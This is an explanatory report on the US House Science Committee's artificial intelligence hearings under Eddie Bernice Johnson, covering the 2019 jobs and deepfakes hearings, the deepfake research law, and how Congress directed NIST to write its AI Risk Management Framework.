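# House Science Committee hearings on artificial intelligence under Eddie Bernice Johnson, 2019–2022

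## The committee, its agencies and its AI hearings

The US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee) writes legislation for the federal government's civilian research agencies. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Democrat from Texas, chaired it from 2019 to 2022, during the 116th and 117th Congresses, and it held several hearings on artificial intelligence in that time. One in September 2019 was on jobs, and another that month was on deepfakes (video, images or sound made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not). A hearing in September 2022 was on "trustworthy AI", the committee's term for AI that is, among other things, accurate, safe, secure, explainable, private and free of harmful bias. Between the 2019 and 2022 hearings, Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the 2020 Act),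 which ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI systems.

The committee prints transcripts of these hearings, but it is harder to find out what the hearings changed. Much testimony has no visible effect on the law, and some comes too late to affect the law under discussion. The 2022 hearing, for example, took place 21 months after the 2020 Act took effect, so it could review NIST's work but could not have prompted it.

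### What the committee can and cannot do

The House created the Science Committee in July 1958 as the Committee on Science and Astronautics, in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik 1 the year before, as Johnson recounted in the committee's *116th Congress Oversight Plan* (2019). The committee may write legislation only on subjects listed in House rules, which are reprinted in its *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2019). Nearly all are agencies or fields of research: NIST, the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA, the National Weather Service, civilian energy laboratories, environmental research, and scientific research in general. The committee may also review any law, program or government activity related to nonmilitary research and development.

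Nothing on the list covers the conduct of companies that build or sell AI. House rules assign consumer protection, for example, to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Science Committee can tell a research agency to study a problem, write guidance or start a grant program. It can also authorize money for the work, but Congress must provide that money in a separate spending bill. Its members can discuss regulation because one subcommittee's remit includes regulatory policies that affect technology development. But a bill to license AI developers, or to make a website take down deepfakes, would mainly fall to other committees.

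The committee influences AI through its agencies. NIST, a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, develops ways to test and compare technologies and helps write technical standards. It cannot fine companies or order them to do anything, so its guidance gains force only when somebody else requires people to follow it. Congress arranged this for internet-connected devices in a December 2020 law. Under that law, summarized in the House Science Committee's *Report of Activities of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2021), NIST recommends security requirements and the White House budget office issues matching guidelines for federal agencies. The AI guidance in the 2020 Act, however, is voluntary.

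NSF pays for university research and science education. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican, described NSF's AI work in a written statement included in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the House Science Committee's transcript of a June 2019 hearing. He said NSF supported basic research in machine learning, work on the security, robustness and explainability of AI systems, and a program on AI and society that it ran jointly with the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition.

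### Johnson, Lucas and Stevens

Johnson had been the committee's ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) under the previous chair, Texas Republican Lamar Smith. As chair, she could call extra meetings, issue subpoenas, and decide whether a bill went to a subcommittee or stayed with the full committee. Subcommittee chairs needed her agreement to schedule meetings. Lucas was ranking member throughout her four years as chair. As the minority, Republicans had a third of the committee's budget after shared costs, and a majority of them could insist on calling their own witnesses for at least one day of hearings on a subject.

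Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee in both Congresses. The subcommittee covers NIST, NSF, computing and science education, and it held the hearings on jobs and on trustworthy AI. The Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee, which can look into anything within the full committee's jurisdiction, held the deepfakes hearing.

The Lugar Center's profile, *House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, credits the committee with more agency oversight than many other committees, though it gets little public attention and its activity fell sharply in Smith's last term. AI took up a small part of the committee's time under Johnson. It held 83 numbered hearings in 2019 and 2020, many of them on climate, energy, space and, from March 2020, the coronavirus.

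### How a hearing works

The chair normally announces a hearing at least a week ahead. Staff also issue a hearing charter, which sets out the purpose and the witnesses and often adds background and questions. The charter for a June 2018 hearing on AI fills one page of the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), while the one for September 2022 takes up seven pages of the committee's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). A full charter helps trace influence because staff wrote it before the witnesses spoke, so the spoken testimony did not introduce any idea already in it.

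Witnesses testify by invitation. Each is supposed to file a written statement 48 hours beforehand, and those from outside government must also disclose related federal grants and foreign government payments from that year and the two before. Each witness has five minutes to summarize the statement at the hearing, so most of the substance is in the written version. In June 2019, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, gave a spoken statement that filled two pages of the transcript and a written one that filled 27.

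Members then question the witnesses for five minutes each, alternating between the parties, and nobody gets a second turn until every member who wants a first has had one. For two weeks afterward, members can send more questions in writing, and the answers go into the hearing record. All four witnesses at the June 2019 hearing answered written questions. Two of the four witnesses at the September 2022 hearing did so, one of them from NIST.

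Two members are enough for the committee to take testimony at a hearing, where it makes no decisions. It decides on bills at a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it on.

### How testimony can reach a law

A hearing can inform Congress's work on a law at three stages. Before a bill is drafted, a hearing can help members decide what it should contain. The Energy Subcommittee held a hearing on sustainable transportation on September 18, 2019, which the committee said was meant to inform later legislation. Once a bill has been drafted, witnesses can comment on its wording while members can still change it, as they did at the committee's July 17, 2019, hearing on the Scientific Integrity Act. After enactment, the committee can check whether an agency has done what the law requires. On November 20, 2019, the Environment Subcommittee questioned witnesses including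 the acting head of the federal weather and ocean agency about a forecasting center that Congress had recently authorized. Such a hearing cannot have shaped the law under review, but it may lead the agency to change its work or members to write another bill.

The fact that a hearing came before a bill is weak evidence that it influenced the bill. For example, Senator Gary Peters introduced the Senate version of the PROSWIFT Act, a 2020 law on forecasting space weather, in March 2019. Two subcommittees held a joint hearing on the subject seven months later, on October 23, and Ed Perlmutter of Colorado introduced the House bill a month after that. The House Science Committee lists the hearing in the bill's legislative history. The witnesses may have affected details of the House version, but they did not supply the idea, since the Senate bill already existed.

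Better evidence would be a provision that a witness recommended, that was missing from the earlier draft and the charter, and that appeared in the next version. The case would be stronger still if the sponsor, or the committee in its report on the bill, credited the witness. Even a close match between testimony and text needs some caution, since members and staff choose most of the witnesses and may invite people who already favor what they plan to write.

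Several of the main ideas about AI were circulating before the September 2019 hearings. In June 2018 Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who then chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee, announced that she would introduce a bill that day directing NIST to support the development of AI. In early 2019 the White House told NIST to draw up a federal plan for technical standards for reliable, robust and trustworthy AI. In June 2019 Jim Baird of Indiana, the subcommittee's ranking member, said the committee would work over the next few months on bipartisan legislation for a national AI strategy. COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, a short notice from an association of social science groups, reported the same expectation. The September 2019 witnesses therefore cannot have given the committee the idea of an AI bill or of a role for NIST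 in AI, but they could still affect the bill's content.

### The hearings on AI

In June 2018, under Smith, two subcommittees heard from the Government Accountability Office, the AI company OpenAI and the education group AI4ALL. The witnesses discussed the difference between narrow AI, which does one task, and general AI, which Comstock said was decades away. In June 2019, the full committee heard from Buolamwini, Jack Clark of OpenAI, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute and Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory about bias, work and health care. Johnson complained that the White House treated ethics as an add-on in its AI plans.

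The table lists the later hearings on AI and on closely related questions of online disinformation. It draws on the committee's activity report for 2019 and 2020, the committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2022) for the following two years, and the committee's transcript of the last session. The September 2021 witness list comes from the Benton Institute's event listing, *The Disinformation Black Box* (2021).

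| Date | Subcommittee | Subject | Witnesses | NIST witness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2019 | Research and Technology | AI and the future of work | Arthur Lupia (NSF); Erik Brynjolfsson (MIT); Rebekah Kowalski (ManpowerGroup); Sue Ellspermann (Ivy Tech Community College) | No |
| September 26, 2019 | Investigations and Oversight | Deepfakes and online disinformation | Siwei Lyu (University at Albany); Hany Farid (University of California, Berkeley); Camille François (Graphika) | No |
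| May 19, 2021 | Energy | Scientific computing at the Energy Department, including AI | J. Stephen Binkley (Energy Department); Georgia Tourassi (Oak Ridge); Karen Willcox (University of Texas at Austin); Christopher Monroe (IonQ); Seny Kamara (Brown University) | No |
| September 28, 2021 | Investigations and Oversight | Researchers' access to social media data | Alan Mislove (Northeastern University); Laura Edelson (New York University); Kevin Leicht (University of Illinois) | No |
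| September 29, 2022 | Research and Technology | Trustworthy AI and the management of AI risks | Elham Tabassi (NIST); Charles Isbell (Georgia Tech); Jordan Crenshaw (US Chamber of Commerce); Navrina Singh (Credo AI) | Yes |

The two sessions of 2021 are easy to miss because neither has AI in its title. The May session was mostly about the Energy Department's supercomputers, but the committee's statement of purpose for the session named AI alongside quantum computing and other new methods. The September session, which the subcommittee held online under Bill Foster of Illinois, returned to disinformation two years after the deepfakes hearing. Two of the witnesses came from computing, including Edelson, who helped direct a project called Cybersecurity for Democracy. Leicht was a sociologist. Disinformation lay at the edge of the committee's remit. The committee can support research on it through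 NSF, but private companies hold the data, and a law forcing them to share it would again be largely a matter for other committees.

A looser definition of an AI hearing would include several more hearings. On January 29, 2020, the full committee heard from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on American competitiveness in critical technologies. On March 11, 2020, NIST's director, Walter Copan, was the only witness at a hearing on renewing his agency's legal authority. The committee described the hearing's purpose as a review of NIST's laboratories, work with industry, buildings and budget, and did not mention AI. Other hearings covered the use of technology against human trafficking (July 2020 and February 2022), technical standards (March 2022) and privacy in the use of biometrics (June 2022).

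None of the committee's 2020 hearings, held while the 2020 Act was before Congress, had the bill as its stated subject, and the committee did not use a hearing to ask witnesses how they would change the text. If testimony to the committee shaped the Act, it was most likely testimony given before the bill existed, especially in June and September 2019.

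## The September 2019 hearings on jobs and deepfakes

The Research and Technology Subcommittee held its hearing on jobs on September 24, before the committee had introduced its AI bill. Two days later, the Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee held its hearing on deepfakes, but the full committee had already approved a deepfake bill on September 25. The jobs witnesses therefore had more chance to influence legislation, although much of what they proposed was outside the committee's jurisdiction.

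### Tasks and occupations

Haley Stevens opened the jobs hearing with a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute estimate that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, testified that this need not eliminate half of all jobs, because each occupation is a bundle of tasks and machine learning does some of them well and others badly (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, 2019). A radiologist's job, for example, consists of 27 tasks. Machine learning had become good at reading medical images but was of little use for counseling patients. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that AI would affect all or nearly all occupations but fully automate few, if any.

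This argument leaves open how many people each occupation will employ. A hospital whose software reads scans may still need radiologists, but fewer of them. Brynjolfsson, however, was more worried about slow productivity growth and inequality than about mass unemployment, which he did not expect. US productivity grew by an average of 2.8 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 but by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005, despite the advances in AI. He thought businesses had fallen behind the technology because they had been slow to change their processes and retrain their workers. On inequality, he said no economic law guaranteed that everyone would gain from new technology, and pointed out that median income had barely grown since the late 1990s.

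Brynjolfsson also said that AI was "very far" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that spans the full range of human intelligence. He gave no date, but the remark has held up poorly. By 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies expected such systems within a few years. Language models were also being used for coaching and persuasion, two of the skills he had listed as harder to automate.

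His claim about tasks has held up better, although an occupation can survive and still become harder to enter. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to other workers, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

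Brynjolfsson made five recommendations:

1. Invest more in education, and redesign it around skills that machines lack, such as creativity and dealing with people.
2. Tax capital and labor more evenly, and expand the tax credit for low-paid workers.
3. Reverse the cuts in federal research spending.
4. Admit more highly skilled immigrants, which his MIT students had unanimously told him to press for.
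5. Make it easier to start a business, for example by separating health coverage from employment.

Only research and parts of education fell within the committee's jurisdiction, so most of this program could not go directly from the hearing into a bill.

### Employers, colleges and NSF

Rebekah Kowalski of the staffing company ManpowerGroup presented her company's research on employers. More than 90 percent of the employers expected digital technology to affect them within two years. Some 87 percent planned to keep or increase their workforce, 9 percent expected to cut it, and 4 percent did not know. These figures are weak evidence about the long-run effect of AI because they reflect short-term plans and concern digital technology in general.

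Kowalski also described a 2017 study in which ManpowerGroup and MXD, a digital manufacturing institute, identified 165 new or significantly changed roles in manufacturing. About 28 percent of them were on the production floor. She estimated that preparing workers there for more digital jobs would take one to two years. The roles also included an ethicist, who would decide how far a company should go with a technology. Companies tended to pass that decision between their IT, risk and legal departments, she said.

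Sue Ellspermann, president of Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, wanted to retrain workers before they lost their jobs. Employers pay into state unemployment insurance funds, which support people after a layoff, and Indiana's fund had a $900 million surplus. She asked Congress to let a state and its community colleges experiment with spending part of that money on retraining once an employer had decided to adopt a new technology, which might be a year or 18 months before the layoffs.

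This was the most specific proposal of the afternoon, but unemployment insurance is outside the Science Committee's jurisdiction. No member raised the risk that money spent on training in good years would not be available in a recession. Ellspermann herself recalled that most states' funds had been in deficit several years earlier.

Arthur Lupia, who headed NSF's social science directorate, was the only witness from an agency the committee oversees. He described NSF's program on the future of work, which pays engineers, AI specialists and workplace researchers to design technology together. One project was an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that would help people move heavy objects and give them information through augmented reality. Another, at Purdue University, would turn a skilled worker's knowledge into a simulation so that 50 apprentices could shadow one expert. Most of the awards were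 new, and Lupia had few results to report.

Only Stevens, Jim Baird and Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, asked questions. When Stevens asked about robots in the workplace, Lupia said researchers needed to know when people should trust them. A worker who overrides a robot too early disrupts production, but waiting too long may let it do damage. Marshall asked Ellspermann how NSF could help community colleges. She wanted help keeping laboratory equipment up to date, since colleges needed new technology at the same time as industry and had much less money than research universities.

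Stevens also asked Brynjolfsson about ethics. He said a system trained on past human decisions about hiring, loans or parole could repeat or amplify the biases in them. He added that it was hard to see why a neural network had made a particular recommendation, but that researchers could feed it many inputs with varied characteristics and compare the outputs to find the bias. He thought this might make a machine's biases easier to correct than a person's.

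Baird repeated his June statement that work on a bipartisan AI bill would follow within months, and Stevens said the witnesses' testimony would guide the committee. The provision of the 2020 Act most likely to reflect the hearing ordered NSF to commission a National Academies study of AI's effects on the workforce. Brynjolfsson, who had called for research into the skills workers would need, later co-chaired the study, which was published in 2024.

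The link is suggestive but not strong. Before any witness spoke, Stevens had asked how the government could get a better picture of the labor outlook. Brynjolfsson had also co-chaired an earlier Academies study of technology and work, published in 2017, so he was an obvious choice regardless of the hearing.

### How Lyu made the fake video

Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, chaired the deepfakes hearing. Early on, she announced that Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican and Green Beret, could not attend and had sent a video. On the screen, Waltz warned about deepfakes and then cheered for Navy's football team against Army. The video was fake, and the real Waltz was there to disown it. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Albany, explained how he and his colleagues had made it, as the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Online Imposters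 and Disinformation* (2020) records:

1. They needed a source, whose expressions they would copy, and a target, whose face would appear on screen. The source was Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, whose staff supplied a video of him.
2. Waltz, the target, had consented, but his office supplied no footage. Lyu's team searched the internet for about 30 minutes and found one suitable YouTube video, a minute long.
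3. They used the two videos to train deep neural networks.
4. The trained networks extracted Beyer's facial expressions and generated a video of Waltz with the same expressions.
5. The team left Beyer's original audio unchanged.

The computer and its graphics processor cost about $3,000. Training and production took about eight hours and ran automatically once the team had set a few parameters. Lyu did not distribute his software, but he said anyone could download similar programs free from GitHub, a site for sharing code.

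The demonstration showed that a face could be faked cheaply and with very little footage. The words came from Beyer's own recording, so it did not show the same for a voice. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told members that separate software could already synthesize a particular person's speech.

Sherrill asked how likely a convincing deepfake of a candidate was in the 2020 election, on a scale of 1 to 10. Farid said five, partly because simpler kinds of disinformation still worked. He thought politicians dismissing real videos as deepfakes would be a larger danger and would come sooner. Lyu would not give a number but called the possibility substantial.

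### Signing real footage and detecting fakes

Farid divided the technical defenses into two groups. Proactive methods show that footage is real. Camera software extracts a digital signature when the footage is recorded, and anyone can later check whether the file still matches it. Farid said this approach was well understood and could handle billions of uploads a day. Its weakness is that people must use the software and social media companies must build the signatures into their systems, so footage without a signature may still be genuine.

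Reactive methods detect fakes by searching a file for statistical, geometric or physical traces of manipulation, so they work on footage from any camera. But Farid said no universal method was fast and accurate enough for the volume of material people upload. Lyu added that the contest would not end, because the makers of fakes would adapt to each new detector. Both wanted more federal money for detection.

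Farid had also helped develop a third tool, PhotoDNA, which finds copies of known images of child sexual abuse. He said it could also stop a known deepfake from spreading. However, somebody must first identify the fake, and people may have seen it by then.

Both of Farid's main points still apply. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues found that open-source detectors did far worse on fakes that had circulated online in 2024 than on older academic test sets. Signing has advanced further, and some cameras and phones now attach signed records under a shared industry standard called C2PA, but much of the footage online still has none.

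Camille François of Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, thought the focus on fake content was too narrow. The most sophisticated operators she had seen tended to use authentic material against their targets. A detector would not flag such material, because the deception lies in who is spreading it and to whom. Since October 2018, she said, Twitter had disclosed more than 25,000 accounts linked to information operations in 10 countries. Investigators needed platform data to find these campaigns, but the platforms released it haphazardly and in formats that were hard to use.

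Much of the questioning was about the platforms. Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat, asked why a company would tolerate fake accounts, and Farid replied that they increased the user numbers reported to advertisers. He said 20 years of self-regulation had not worked and called for regulatory pressure. François wanted clearer rules, stricter enforcement and more openness about what companies removed. Beyer asked her for material that could help the Energy and Commerce Committee with its work on the platforms.

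### The deepfake bill

Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 4355 on September 17, nine days before the hearing. The bill was named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces fakes while another tries to detect them, and both improve by competing. Lyu stressed that his software did not use a GAN. The bill still covered his method because it included other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content.

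The committee settled much of H.R. 4355 before the witnesses spoke. Gonzalez's replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 4355* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2019), is dated September 20. Three days later, Beyer's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2019) added research on tools such as watermarks for generated media. The same night, Wexton's separate amendment of the same title (2019) added research on how to teach the public to recognize fakes. The committee adopted all three by voice vote on September 25 (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 4373, H.R. 4372, and H.R. 4355*, 2019).

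At the hearing the next day, Farid recommended both watermarks and public education. The final law includes provisions on both, but the public hearing came too late to prompt either. The committee had approved Wexton's amendment the day before she asked the witnesses what a public education campaign should contain. Sherrill mentioned that a change in the congressional schedule had forced her to move the hearing, and staff may have consulted the witnesses privately before the markup.

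Johnson did use the hearing to argue for the bill, describing Lyu's demonstration to members when the House debated it on December 9 (Congressional Record, 2019). The House passed the bill by voice vote. The Senate version came from Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican. The bill's history in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) lists two hearings by other committees but omits the one with Lyu, Farid and François. The Senate version became law on December 23, 2020.

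Congress's *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) requires NSF to support research on manipulated content, which may include detection, watermarking, people's reactions to fakes and public education. NIST must support research toward measurements and standards for examining GANs and similar technologies. It must also consult companies and academics, and consider whether a continuing joint effort to write voluntary standards is feasible. The two agencies had a year to report to Congress on possible research with the private sector, including digital media companies.

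The law requires nothing of deepfake makers or platforms. Farid had warned that forensic technology would be useless without the platforms' cooperation, but Congress asked only for a report on that cooperation.

The law probably led to little new research at NSF. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, found that NSF was already doing the required work through existing grants. It expected NIST to need 10 more employees and put the total cost at $6 million over 2020–2025, if Congress provided the money. It is unclear whether the agencies delivered their joint report by the December 2021 deadline. In 2024, NIST published a broad review of ways to label and detect synthetic content, but under a 2023 executive order.

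### Lyu's call for ethics training

Lyu asked for three changes at NSF: a new program for emerging technologies such as deepfakes, controls on the release of AI code that people could misuse, and compulsory ethics training for the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on AI projects it funds. H.R. 4355, the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act*, contained none of these. The version the House passed listed "the ethics of the technology" as a possible subject for research, though not for training, and the enacted law omits those words.

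The America COMPETES Act of 2007 already required institutions applying for NSF research grants to have a plan to train students and postdoctoral researchers in the responsible conduct of research. Lyu's proposal would have added training on the potential harms of AI.

Congress later addressed ethics at NSF in two laws, mainly through grant applications. In the 2020 Act, it told NSF to report on options for requiring an ethics or risk statement from some or all applicants. The report was to follow a National Academies study of responsible computing research that NSF had already arranged. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress gave NSF two years to change its instructions so that applicants must address ethical and societal considerations. It also extended the 2007 training requirement to faculty and other senior researchers.

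The 2022 training provision comes closest to what Lyu wanted, but it covers every field NSF funds and includes nothing specific to AI. Neither law mentions him or the hearing, so the only evidence of his influence is a loose resemblance. The Academies study is a better-documented source for the 2020 provision, since Congress named it in the text.

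## How NIST was ordered to write an AI risk framework

Nearly six months after the September 2019 hearings, Johnson and Lucas introduced the AI bill the committee had promised. H.R. 6216, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, was mostly about coordinating and funding federal research. A little over a page of it directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.

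### From H.R. 6216 to the defense bill

The House referred the bill to the Science Committee on March 12, 2020, the day it was introduced. *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), an entry in LegiScan's legislation database, lists 17 sponsors, 11 Democrats and six Republicans, and records that the bill died in committee. The committee never marked up the bill, so it never wrote the report that would normally explain what each clause was for.

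The text became law as part of the annual defense authorization bill, to which members of Congress often attach bills that might not otherwise get a vote. The House added a version of the AI bill to its defense bill in July 2020, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on the final wording in early December. Both chambers passed the defense bill that month, but President Trump vetoed it on December 23 for reasons unrelated to AI. The House voted to override the veto on December 28, and the Senate did the same on January 1, 2021.

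This explains why official documents give different dates for the 2020 Act. The charter for the September 2022 hearing gives December 2020, when Congress passed the text. The US Code gives January 1, 2021, when the Senate's vote completed the override. January 1 is the correct enactment date, and NIST's deadline ran from it.

### What Congress asked for

The enacted order is in a section of the US Code called *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020). Much of it matches H.R. 6216. Both versions called the framework voluntary, required periodic updates, and directed NIST to collaborate with public and private organizations, including NSF and the Energy Department. Both also said that NIST "shall work to develop" the framework within two years, which is a weaker instruction than an order to publish it by then.

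The required contents changed more. H.R. 6216 had seven items and the law has six.

| Subject | H.R. 6216 as introduced | The law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, guidelines and methods | For assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems and mitigating risks *to* them | For developing trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating risks *from* them |
| Common definitions | Aspects and levels of trustworthiness, including safety, privacy, fairness, bias and explainability | Aspects only, with interpretability added to the list |
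| Implementation | Guidance and steps for managing risk | No separate item |
| Case studies | Specific to particular sectors | Of the framework's implementation, in any sector |
| International standards | Align with them as fully as possible | Align with them "as appropriate" |
| Consensus standards and industry practice | Incorporate them | Incorporate them |
| Limits on NIST | May not require specific solutions, or specific technology products or services | May not require specific technology products or services |

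The change from "to" to "from" matters most. Taken literally, the first version covered threats to AI systems, such as hacking, while the enacted version covers harm that AI systems might do. The drafters probably meant the latter, since their list of definitions already included fairness and bias. Congress also extended the framework to the development of AI systems, whereas H.R. 6216 had mentioned only assessment and mitigation.

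Most of the other changes gave NIST more discretion. It no longer had to find a case study for each of several sectors, and it could decide how closely to follow international standards. Congress also gave NIST more discretion over the rest of its AI work. H.R. 6216 would have required NIST to support research on measuring AI and produce data sets for researchers, but the law only allows it to. NIST still had to work on the framework, though organizations can choose whether to use it.

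Both versions authorized the same sums for NIST: $64 million in fiscal year 2021, $70.4 million in 2022, $77.44 million in 2023, $85.18 million in 2024 and $93.7 million in 2025, or about $391 million over five years. The money was for all the AI work in the section, and Congress still had to appropriate it. In July 2020 the House Appropriations Committee proposed raising NIST's AI research budget by at least $10 million over the previous year.

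### Where the idea came from

Whoever drafted the AI clause in H.R. 6216 very likely worked from the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014. In that law, Congress gave NIST a continuing role in writing voluntary guidance on cyber risks. It told the agency to incorporate consensus standards and industry best practices, to align with international standards as fully as possible, and not to require specific solutions or technology products. H.R. 6216 repeats all of this, some of it word for word. NIST had also published a privacy framework in January 2020, two months before Johnson and Lucas introduced their bill, so a framework for AI was an obvious next step.

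NIST had already linked risk management to AI. On August 9, 2019, before either September hearing, it submitted *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the standards plan the White House had requested. The plan named nine areas for standards, including safety, trustworthiness and risk management. It recommended research to support risk management standards, including ways to monitor and reduce risks, but its summary of recommendations does not include a framework. The publication record (Tabassi, Carnahan and colleagues, 2019) lists Elham Tabassi as the plan's first author. Tabassi represented NIST before the Research and Technology Subcommittee three years later.

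Earlier bills help explain the national initiative more than they explain the framework. Dan Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act in April 2019, and Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act the next month. Both bills proposed a coordinated federal research program, with money for NIST to work on measurements and standards. Lipinski later became one of the original sponsors of H.R. 6216.

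The evidence that the 2019 hearings led to the clause is weaker. The September witnesses' concerns about bias and fakes fit the law's list of trustworthy qualities, but no one from NIST testified at either hearing. NIST's director did appear before the committee on March 11, 2020, the day before H.R. 6216 was introduced, but the bill was more than 35 pages long and must have been almost finished by then. The hearings may have strengthened members' interest in the risks of AI, but no record links the clause to a witness.

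Business groups also asked for the framework. On June 1, 2020, 81 days after the bill was introduced, five of them wrote to the leaders of the House subcommittee that funds NIST. They wanted the report accompanying NIST's annual funding bill to tell the agency to begin work on an AI risk management framework. The five were the software industry association BSA, CompTIA, the Consumer Technology Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and the US Chamber of Commerce's technology center (BSA, 2020).

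The groups argued that AI's risks varied too much between applications for a single technical or policy solution, and that NIST had the right experience from its work on cybersecurity and privacy. They also expected a NIST framework to influence AI rules abroad. Companies had an interest in this approach because voluntary guidance lets them decide how to follow it. However, the groups did not present the framework as a substitute for regulation in their letter.

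The groups got what they asked for within about six weeks. In its report of July 16, the House Appropriations Committee directed NIST to set up a process, with outside participants, for identifying the steps needed to develop a framework. NIST was to establish the process and a timeline within 180 days of the funding bill's enactment, then report twice a year until the framework was public. The letter probably influenced the appropriators, given the timing and how closely the directive matched the request, although the committee did not credit the groups. The letter cannot have been the source of H.R. 6216.

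Agencies usually follow the language in a committee report, even though it is not law, because the same committee decides their budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2021 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, the funding law was signed on December 27, 2020. That was five days before the 2020 Act took effect. NIST would therefore probably have started on some kind of framework even without Johnson and Lucas's bill. The 2020 Act gave the work a firmer legal basis, listed what the framework had to contain and required NIST to keep it up to date.

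In a July 2021 Federal Register notice, NIST cited both the appropriators' report and the 2020 Act as its direction from Congress. It added that the work was consistent with the 2019 plan and with recommendations from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but it did not mention a hearing.

### From a request for comments to version 1.0

The July 2021 notice was a request for information, which agencies use to collect public comments before drafting. In it, NIST admitted that defining trustworthiness in a testable way "remains a work in progress". NIST asked organizations how they managed AI risks, which qualities they looked for in a system, and where existing standards fell short.

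NIST also used the notice to settle much of the framework's design. It wanted plain language that executives could follow and an approach that would suit organizations of any size, in any industry and under any country's laws. It proposed a catalog of outcomes instead of uniform requirements. An organization could respond to a risk by avoiding, reducing, sharing, transferring or accepting it. Because acceptance is allowed, a company can follow the framework without removing a risk it has found.

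NIST originally gave the public three weeks to comment, then extended the deadline to September 15 (NIST, 2021). One submission, published by Stanford University as *Response to "Request for Information"*, supported the project but called it monumental. NIST's earlier frameworks each covered one kind of digital risk, such as cybersecurity. AI can be part of almost any digital system, so the submission argued that Congress had in effect asked for a framework for digital risks in general.

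NIST held its first workshop in October 2021 and published a concept paper that December. It released the first full draft on March 17, 2022, and held another workshop later that month. The second draft came out on August 18, six weeks before Tabassi testified, and a third workshop followed in October. NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations. It released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on January 26, 2023, 25 days after the two-year mark.

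### Govern, map, measure, manage

The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions, which it breaks into 72 specific outcomes. Governing means setting policies and deciding who is responsible. Mapping means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and how it might fail. Measuring means testing for those failures, and managing means deciding what to do about them. The order is flexible, and governing continues throughout.

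Suppose that a hospital wants to buy software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It could apply the functions as follows:

1. **Govern.** The hospital puts a senior doctor in charge of the software, with authority to switch it off. It writes a policy on who reviews errors, and its contract obliges the vendor to report changes to the model.
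2. **Map.** Staff record that the software will support nurses' judgment and will not order treatment. They identify two main failures: missed cases, and so many false alarms that nurses start to ignore them. They also note that the vendor trained the model on patients from other hospitals, who may have been younger.
3. **Measure.** For three months the software runs in the background without showing anyone its warnings. Staff compare its predictions with doctors' diagnoses. It catches 80 of 100 sepsis cases in patients under 65 but only 55 of 100 in older patients. Staff also count the false alarms and write down anything they could not measure.
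4. **Manage.** The hospital decides to use the software only for patients under 65 while the vendor retrains it. It keeps the usual checks for everyone, reviews the error rates each month and plans how to withdraw the software if they get worse.

A less careful hospital could have seen the same results and turned the software on for everybody. NIST lets each organization set its own tolerance for risk, so it does not say what share of cases a system must catch or how large a gap between age groups is acceptable. The framework makes it more likely that somebody will find the gap and have to decide what to do about it, but it does not ensure a good decision.

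Version 1.0 does well on four of the law's six items. It follows international standards in many of its definitions, incorporates consensus standards and industry practice, and requires no particular product. It describes the main qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy, explainability and the management of harmful bias, but has no separate definition of ethics, which was on Congress's list.

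The framework meets the other two requirements less well. Version 1.0 has no case studies of organizations using it, and NIST listed them as future work. It covers development, assessment and mitigation, as Congress asked, but mostly describes outcomes to aim for and leaves detailed suggestions to a companion playbook. A bipartisan House task force complained in 2024 that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and was not a standards document, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* (May 2026). That description is fair, but Congress had asked for a framework that would apply to every sector, and one document could hardly have set detailed standards for hospitals, banks and power stations alike.

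### The framework in 2025 and 2026

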